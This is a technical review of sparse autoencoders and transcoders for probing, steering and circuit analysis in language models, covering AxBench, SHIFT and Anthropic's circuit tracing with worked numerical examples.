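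In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but many of the sentences it fired on were labelled grammatical. Several of those, such as "He will can go", are plainly ungrammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 sentences, their majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent probe, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

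One would hope for this from a latent learned without the faulty labels. However, all three classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

Linear probes could reveal these flaws too. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled CoLA sentences, and when the group ran the AI-text probe over 2.8 million ordinary tokens, it responded most to punctuation. Kantamneni and Engels still found the work considerably easier with latents, because public tools already provide descriptions and examples for them. They add that their linear-probe method might miss a misleading cue that is only the second or third most important, whereas a list of latents would show it separately.

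### Detecting known concepts or discovering unknown ones

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that these studies test autoencoders on the wrong task. Probing and steering start with a concept the user has named, so labelled examples exist or can be made, and a supervised method can use them directly. Discovery means finding concepts the user has not named. For example, an auditor may want to know what biases a model's decisions, or a health researcher what in a patient's records predicts an illness, without having a list of candidates. The paper argues that the negative results concern known concepts and that the recent successes come from discovery.

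Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind study on related grounds. He expects that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise much better than linear ones. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't a claim about autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts.

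A reader of the DeepMind post went further and argued that latents are nearly linear functions of the activation, so a probe on them can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. That isn't quite right, because latents cut off negative values. For example, the background section describes two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so the activation is 1, −1 or 0. Detecting whether either feature is present means separating 1 and −1 from 0. No single cut-off does this, so a linear probe fails, but a classifier that adds two latents, one for each direction, succeeds.

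*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) develops this point for models with more features than dimensions. In its experiments, linear probes fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Autoencoders also fail to recover the underlying variables on these combinations, but sparse coding, which searches for the best set of active features separately for each input, succeeds. A good dictionary could therefore beat a linear probe in principle, though the autoencoders in these studies don't.

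The argument that autoencoders help with discovery is plausible, and their faults matter less for discovery than for detection. A latent that misses some examples of a concept can still suggest a hypothesis for the user to check by other means, though a concept with no latent is easy to overlook. But autoencoders need to be compared with strong baselines for discovery as much as for detection. Another DeepMind researcher, who regards autoencoders as ordinary unsupervised learning, somewhat like clustering, points out that nobody yet knows whether they generate better hypotheses than methods that use only a model's outputs and need no compute-heavy training.

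Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He sees more value in cases where a user knows of a misleading cue but has no data that separate it from the real one. In earlier work on classifying professions, he and his colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by switching off latents that people had judged irrelevant, without using gender labels. He concedes that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, so the task was easier than it first seemed.

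## Steering and editing a model's behaviour

To make a model write about baseball, a user finds a latent for baseball and pushes the model's activations along the latent's decoder direction while the model generates text. Steering relies mainly on this direction, while probing relies on the latent's encoder, so an autoencoder could do well at probing and badly at steering, as the impure directions in the tests on artificial data suggested.

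### Adding and clamping

Let *d* be a latent's decoder direction and *m* the highest activation on record for it. Steering by addition changes each activation *a* to

a + s × m × d

where the user chooses the steering factor *s*. Clamping sets the latent's activation *z* to a fixed value *v* and leaves the other latents and the reconstruction error as they were. The result is

a + (v − z) × d

When the latent is inactive, *z* is zero, so clamping it to *v* is the same as adding *v* × *d*. Clamping to zero is a common way to remove a concept.

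The user sets the strength in both methods, so shrinkage should hardly matter for steering. Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders can steer better than ReLU ones only if their directions are better, and the study of gated autoencoders found only a marginal improvement in the dictionary.

### What unclean latents do to an edit

In the hedging example from the background section, the latent for A also writes 0.3 of B. If steering toward A takes five times the latent's normal strength, the steering also adds 1.5 of B, which is more than an ordinary occurrence of B. Changing the strength doesn't fix this, because it scales both concepts together.

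Absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder direction intact, so adding the "starts with S" direction should still work, but edits that depend on the latent's activation can fail. Clamping the "S" latent to zero does nothing on the word "short", because that latent is already inactive there and another latent contributes the "S" direction. A safety rule that intervenes only when a latent fires would likewise miss cases where absorption keeps the latent inactive.

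Clamping to a high value instead overshoots on S-words where the latent is inactive. Suppose *v* is 3 and every S-word contains the "S" direction at strength 1. On "sun", the latent's activation is 1, so clamping adds 2 and brings the direction's total strength to 3. On "short", the activation is 0, so clamping adds 3 and brings the total to 4.

### AxBench: latents against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. It used 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia, a public site with automatically generated descriptions of latents. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, so the benchmark tested only the JumpReLU design. For the 2B model, it used autoencoders trained on the base version because none existed for the chat version.

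For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 different strengths. GPT-4o mini gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, whether it related to the instruction and whether it read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 1, 2 and 2 gets 3/(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best strength, and the other five to test it.

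Most of the rival methods learned from 144 synthetic examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Difference in means takes the average activation on examples with the concept, subtracts the average on those without it, and uses the result as a steering direction. LoRA finetunes the model through small added weight matrices, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

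| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B only, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

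Prompting scored more than five times as high as the latents. The last three rows show that good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. Choosing the latent that best separated the labelled examples improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents.

Every concept on the benchmark's list is the description of an existing latent, which favours autoencoders. But a latent with a wrong description fails even if it steers perfectly toward something else. Wu and colleagues say that the descriptions tend to be about single tokens and miss abstract concepts, which accounts for part of the low score.

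Hedging probably doesn't explain why latents steered worse than difference in means, because difference in means also mixes correlated concepts. If feature B is more common in examples of A than in other examples, subtracting the averages leaves P(B|A) − P(B|not A) of B in the direction. This is the same formula as for a hedged latent, although here the probabilities come from the synthetic examples. AxBench also doesn't check for unwanted concepts, so a hedged latent loses points only if the extra concept makes the answer less fluent or less relevant. A design with purer latents might therefore not score much higher.

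Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, which scored 0.088 against 0.165 for addition. A gap this large is surprising, since the two methods should be identical wherever the latent is inactive. However, their published formula for clamping omits the encoder's bias and threshold, so clamping differs from addition even where the latent is inactive. If their code does the same, that could explain some of the gap.

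### Latents that detect and latents that change the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench mostly used the wrong latents. In one example, a layer-8 latent fires on the word "primary". Strong steering with it made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 latent for "hair" steered much better. At a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

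To tell the two apart, they first find the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most if it passes straight to the model's final output step. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and compute

(1 − r/V) × p

Here *p* is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, *r* is its rank among all tokens and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value with steering minus the value without it. If amplifying the "hair" latent makes "hair" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

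| Latent | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| "primary", layer 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 |
| "hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.81 |

Few latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third. Removing latents with an output score below 0.01, about 60% of the sample, made steered texts contain more of the expected tokens, while removing the same number at random made no clear difference. This test is partly circular, and less independent than AxBench, because the output score and the count of expected tokens use the same list of 20 tokens.

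The distinction between input and output latents has little to do with absorption or hedging. A latent that fires on every "primary" and nothing else would be clean, but it would still produce "school" under strong steering. End-to-end training wouldn't necessarily remove such a latent either, since information about the current word helps the model predict the next one.

### How much better selection helped

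Arad and colleagues reran AxBench on the 9B model and report a two- to threefold improvement over the score that Wu and colleagues published, not over their own score without selection.

| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
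| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |

In Arad and colleagues' rerun, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31, where most of the improvement came before any selection. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain that earlier improvement. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculated the score differently. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the ratings for each answer, while Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five answers, which can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction (ratings of 2, 0 and 2) and another does the reverse (0, 2 and 2). Both answers score 0 under the original method,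 but averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2.

Arad and colleagues didn't rerun the competing methods under the new procedure, which might have raised those methods' scores too, so the table can't show that selected latents beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. The selection also removes concepts from the test along with their latents, and a user who wants one of those concepts still has no good latent for it.

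In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions instead. They matched Gemma Scope latents with the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. With these labels, latents for several sites steered the 9B model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. Leaving out the output score, one step in their selection, lowered the results only modestly, so much of the original deficit may come from bad descriptions. But they too compared their results with LoRA's published score, which was measured on different concepts, and common topics such as baseball may be easier to steer toward.

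Using several latents per concept may also help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activity best tracks a behaviour are often not the best for steering toward it. Latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's can work about as well, so the paper suggests adding latents that represent split-off parts of the concept.

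### Comparing designs under the same selection rule

Few studies vary the autoencoder's design while keeping the selection method fixed. A large one is *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who trained 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each. The autoencoders covered five designs (ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) at six L0 values from about 50 to 820, on three models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B). The researchers tested 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder with AxBench's scoring.

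They compared the output score with their own selection rule, which measures how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next token. If that token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is −ln 0.8 + ln 0.2, or about −1.4. Latents that cause large changes in either direction rank higher, whether or not those changes fit the latents' meanings.

| Average over all designs and L0 values | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
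|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection by confidence at least doubled the average score on every model and raised scores with all five designs. The gain is probably overestimated, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents, some with only a handful, and kept the one that steered best for each autoencoder. Picking the best of several noisy results raises the score even if selecting by confidence doesn't help.

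Of the designs compared, BatchTopK reportedly shows the largest and most stable gains from selection. These gains are percentage improvements over the same autoencoder's score without selection, so BatchTopK could start low, gain the most and still steer less well than another design.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders with higher automated interpretability scores steer better. Before selection, ranking autoencoders by interpretability and by steering gave the same order for about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was strongest at an L0 of about 50 and disappeared at 520 and above. Interpretability did not predict how much an autoencoder gained from selection. A design that improves interpretability scores may therefore do little to improve steering.

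They suggest that interpretable latents steer better when L0 is low, but Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference between sparser and denser Gemma Scope autoencoders when they selected latents with their own method.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares TopK autoencoders trained with and without a penalty on their weights, using the same steering settings for both. In its preliminary search over settings, scaling the steering strength to the typical size of the activations gave the best average rating, but a fixed strength more often produced large changes in the text.

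Wang and colleagues did not test Matryoshka or end-to-end autoencoders, the designs most likely to have different directions. The closest evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders is that they led on the RAVEL test in SAEBench. On that same test, autoencoders with partly frozen decoders matched fully trained ones.

### Why better selection isn't evidence for a better design

Wu et al., Arad et al. and Jørgensen et al. all used JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, so a new architecture can't explain the higher scores in the later studies. The higher scores suggest that these dictionaries contained better steering directions than AxBench had found.

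Selection can also hide a difference between designs. Suppose 20% of latents in design X and 40% in design Y steer well and score 0.5, while the rest score 0.05. Without selection, X averages 0.14 and Y averages 0.23. With a perfect selection rule, both designs score 0.5, although Y has good latents for twice as many concepts. If a study applied selection only to Y, the scores would be 0.5 for Y and 0.14 for X, and most of that gap would come from selection rather than from Y's design.

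Similarly, a better ranking of latents removed most of the L1 crosscoder's apparent deficit against the BatchTopK version.

A fair comparison of designs would test each on the same list of concepts, choose latents by the same rule and count a concept as a failure if the dictionary has no suitable latent for it. It would also check the steered text for concepts that the user didn't ask for, since purer directions should introduce fewer of them.

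## Circuit analysis with autoencoder latents

Circuit analysis is the search for all the latents that contribute to an output and the links between them, whereas steering involves changing one latent and observing the output. The result is a graph, called a circuit, with latents as nodes and edges that show how strongly one latent affects another. The encoder determines whether a latent appears in the graph for a given input, and the decoder determines what that latent affects, so a fault in either can make the graph misleading.

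### From latents to a graph

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits for Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the residual stream and on the outputs of every attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and every MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. They then rewrote each activation as

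activation = latents' contributions + decoder bias + reconstruction error

The circuit includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a separate node. Adding this error to the reconstruction gives exactly the original activation, so the rewritten model produces the same output as the original. The effects of the error nodes show how much the latents leave unexplained.

Their main test was grammar. After "The teacher", the model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The teachers" the reverse. The metric *m* is log P(are) − log P(is). To find a latent's effect on *m*, one could run the model on "The teacher", give the latent the activation it has on "The teachers", and record how *m* changes. Doing this separately for every latent takes too long, so the group estimates

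effect ≈ (slope of *m* with respect to the latent) × (activation on "The teachers" − activation on "The teacher")

If the slope is 0.5 and the activation rises from 0 to 3, the estimated effect is 1.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all latents at once. The estimates were too low for some latents in early layers, so Marks and colleagues used slopes from ten points between the two activations. They kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold and selected edges in a similar way.

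Two scores describe the result. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance remains when every node outside the circuit takes its average value:

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, where the ideal score is 0.

In circuits of autoencoder latents, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair, because a single error node contains a whole vector of unexplained information. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model. The hand-labelled circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does" has 86 nodes, few enough for a person to read, but its faithfulness is only 0.21, so it leaves out most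 of the behaviour.

### SHIFT: removing a gender cue

In the same study, Marks and colleagues used a circuit to repair a biased classifier, a method they call SHIFT. The classifier was trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They found the circuit behind the classifier's answers and inspected each of its 67 latents. They then set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated words.

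| Accuracy on balanced biographies | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four gender and profession combinations with the lowest accuracy. Retraining used only the original biased biographies. When the researchers used neurons instead of latents, they could interpret almost none of the nodes and gave up on the method.

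SHIFT is the best practical result for circuits of latents, and SAEBench's SCR and TPP tests are based on it. It also works with imperfect dictionaries, because a user can remove dozens of latents. If the dictionary splits gender into separate latents for pronouns and names, this does little harm as long as each one appears in the circuit. But the task it was tested on is easy, since deleting gendered words also works well.

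### What each fault does to the graph

Suppose a later node promotes the answer "S" by twice the strength of the "starts with S" direction, and every S-word contains that direction at strength 1. The effect to explain in the graph is then 2. With a clean, accurate dictionary, the "S" latent has an edge of 2 on both "sun" and "short".

With absorption, the "S" latent keeps its edge on "sun" but doesn't activate on "short", where the edge of 2 starts at the "short" latent instead. Someone who sees only the graph for "short" would conclude that the model stores the answer for this specific word and doesn't use a general concept.

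Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve this. Suppose 40% of the S-words in a dataset are absorbed, split equally among 20 words that each have their own latent. The "S" latent then has an average effect of 1.2, and each word latent has an average effect of 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, which Marks and colleagues used for their 86-node circuit, the circuit keeps the "S" latent but drops the other 20, losing 40% of the effect even though the dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly.

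Reconstruction error affects the graph differently. If the "S" latent writes the direction at only 0.7 of its true strength, its edge is 1.4 instead of 2.0, and the remaining 0.6 goes to the error node. The graph includes the right concept but leaves 30% of the effect unexplained.

Hedging adds a false edge to the circuit. In the earlier example, the latent for A also writes 0.3 of B, and the decoder bias writes 0.1 of B. Suppose the output depends only on B, and B at strength 1 has an effect of 2 on it.

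| Input | Edge from A's latent | Bias | Error node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| A with B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 |

The totals are right, but A has an edge that it shouldn't have. On a single prompt, the user can see from the large error node that something is wrong. Averaging over inputs with A hides this. B is present on 40% of those inputs, so the error node's average effect is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, while the false edge stays at 0.6.

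An intervention wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because switching off A's latent also subtracts 0.3 of B from the activation. The output therefore falls by 0.6, as the graph predicts.

A better tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity therefore shrinks the error nodes, while cleaner latents change which concepts the edges start from. Most circuit scores measure only the first improvement. For "short", the clean and absorbed dictionaries each explain the full effect with one latent, so they get the same score. Marks and colleagues noticed that better autoencoders left a smaller share of the effect to error nodes. They suggest using this share to measure quality, but it would not detect absorption.

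### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

Autoencoder latents describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not what the MLP does in between. An edge that crosses the MLP depends on the slopes of all its neurons, which change from one input to the next. A transcoder replaces the MLP with the same encoder-decoder structure as an autoencoder, but trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. Apart from attention and normalisation, a transcoder latent's effect on a later one is then simply its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction.

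A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds circuits in Qwen-3 models with a set of these, each with 163,840 latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) z(1) + D(2→l) z(2) + … + D(l→l) z(l)

Here z(1) contains the activations of the latents at layer 1, and D(1→l) contains their decoder directions for layer *l*. A crosscoder also writes to several layers, but the basic version reads from all of them too, so it doesn't show which layer's output follows from which input.

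### Anthropic's circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They used JumpReLU with the penalty

λ × (sum over latents of tanh(c × ‖d‖ × z))

where *d* joins all of a latent's decoder directions into one vector and *c* is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent costs about λ however strong it is. This mostly avoids shrinkage, but silencing a general latent still saves up to λ, so absorption still pays.

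When the largest transcoder replaced its MLPs, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence. To study a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph. They add error nodes and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly and every edge is linear. Pruning typically removes 90% of the graph's nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour.

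Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found that latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. These and latents for capitals together promote "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

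#### Why cross-layer graphs score higher

Ameisen and colleagues score whole graphs in two ways. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' direct inputs that don't come from error nodes. Marks and colleagues use "completeness" for a different score.

| Example graphs, 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement score |
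|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length can account for much of the gap in replacement scores, but smaller errors can't, because the two graphs leave almost the same share of each node's input unexplained. If 80% of every node's input comes from other nodes, a path of *n* steps keeps 0.8ⁿ of the influence. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If the lengths were the same here, using each graph's completeness score as the share (0.80 and 0.78) would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to those in the table.

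Shorter paths are easier to read but may be less accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain between Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in layer 1. In part of the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other. If the model works this way, the cross-layer graph omits it.

Perturbation tests give mixed support for the graphs. When the researchers switched off one latent, its influence on a second latent in the graph predicted the effect on that second latent, with a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the frozen replacement and in the original model pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed better but were slightly worse at predicting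 the direction of the changes.

#### Splitting, absorption and other limits

Ameisen and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the method's main limits. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all of them. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew. Their example of absorption is a latent for US cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles, but they don't measure how often such gaps occur.

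Their workaround is to group related latents by hand into "supernodes". In a graph for completing an acronym, three latents for the word "Digital" all promoted the letter D, so the researchers treated them as one node. Grouping can also repair absorption in a single graph if the user recognises that the latent for "short" belongs with the one for "S". But grouping takes a lot of work, and the groups a user needs may change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues expect the solution to be a dictionary with several levels of abstraction and mention Matryoshka autoencoders as a candidate.

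The graphs also have limits that have little to do with whether the latents are clean. Error nodes dominated the graph for a disguised request to write malware. The graphs leave out inactive latents, even when their suppression explains the answer. They also don't explain why attention moved a piece of information. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter of the right option but not how it recognised the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia.

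### Transcoders against autoencoders

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared TopK transcoders with TopK autoencoders for the same MLPs. It also tested a skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the MLP's input to its output. The interpretability score below is the accuracy on the same kind of automated test that SAEBench uses.

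| Model and *k* | Interpretability: autoencoder / transcoder / skip | Rise in prediction loss: autoencoder / transcoder / skip |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 70.2% / 78.7% / 80.9% | 1.10% / 1.23% / 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 67.2% / 77.5% / 81.1% | 0.79% / 1.46% / 0.59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 71.7% / – / 79.4% | 1.50% / – / 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 75.8% / – / 79.6% | 1.60% / – / 0.53% |

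Skip transcoders' gains in interpretability and prediction have different sources. On Pythia-160M, plain transcoders were already much more interpretable than autoencoders, although they damaged the model's predictions more. The skip connection improves the predictions by letting part of the MLP's output bypass the latents, but a circuit analysis still has to explain that part.

Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders were more interpretable than autoencoders but showed similar absorption, though the absorption results were noisy. They point out that a transcoder changes what the dictionary predicts but doesn't make training better at finding features, and they suggest that Matryoshka training could help both transcoders and autoencoders. They expect skip transcoders to produce better circuits but did not test this.

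Other comparisons disagree about reconstruction. Shi and colleagues note that one study found transcoders equal to or better than autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while the developers of Gemma Scope found them strictly worse at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that transcoders match or modestly outperform autoencoders on an image generator in all six settings it covers.

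The most direct evidence that transcoders learn cleaner directions than autoencoders comes from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a model in which each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's directions matched those vectors much better than the autoencoder's, with an average cosine similarity 53% higher, and its error was 3.8 times lower. The advantage may be smaller in ordinary language models, whose MLPs are less sparse.

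### Activation functions inside a cross-layer transcoder

*Cross-Layer TopK* comes closest to testing how the activation functions affect circuits. It compares them in cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. For each token, the usual TopK rule keeps ten latents active in every layer. The new rule pools the layers and keeps the 360 strongest latents, ranked by activation times decoder norm, so that layers that are hard to reconstruct can use more.

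| Activation function | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 3.0% in training |
| TopK per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Pooling moved active latents from the last layers to the middle ones, where more than 40% of the variance had been unexplained. Reconstruction got slightly worse in the last nine layers and better in the other 27. The paper also reports higher replacement and completeness scores for the pooled version and attributes them to the better reconstruction. These gains come from smaller error nodes, and the comparison does not show that the latents are cleaner.

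Two of the rival designs might have done better with different training or thresholds. 41% of JumpReLU's latents died, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues had few dead latents with JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, so its deficit is partly a training problem. BatchTopK left only 27.0% of the variance unexplained in training, but got worse when fixed thresholds replaced the batch-wide limit. Each latent had its own threshold, estimated only from batches in which it fired, which made the thresholds too high for rare latents. The single shared threshold that Bussmann and colleagues used for autoencoders would avoid this bias.

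### Are transcoder latents better than neurons?

Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) later qualified this finding in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the strongest neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the result. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little to the model's predictions, which was also the argument for end-to-end training.

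Many transcoder latents were close copies of neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, latents whose encoder and decoder both matched a single neuron accounted for roughly half of all activity in late layers. For all but one transcoder, they also made up at least 40% of the nodes in the late part of attribution graphs. These latents most closely matched how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

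Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only latents that copy neurons reappear when someone retrains the transcoder from a different random start. Their counts support this better for narrow dictionaries than for wide ones. Neuron copies made up 78% of the latents that reappeared in a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, but 48% in a dictionary of a million.

At the sparsity levels people use in practice, Gemma Scope transcoders, which use JumpReLU, had higher replacement scores than the strongest neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. This doesn't show that JumpReLU makes better circuits, because the two sets of transcoders differ in more than their activation function.

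Transcoder latents were clearly better than neurons at narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the best latent and the best neuron and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The latent responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases and the neuron in almost none, even though the neurons detected the same phrases with an average AUC of 0.988.
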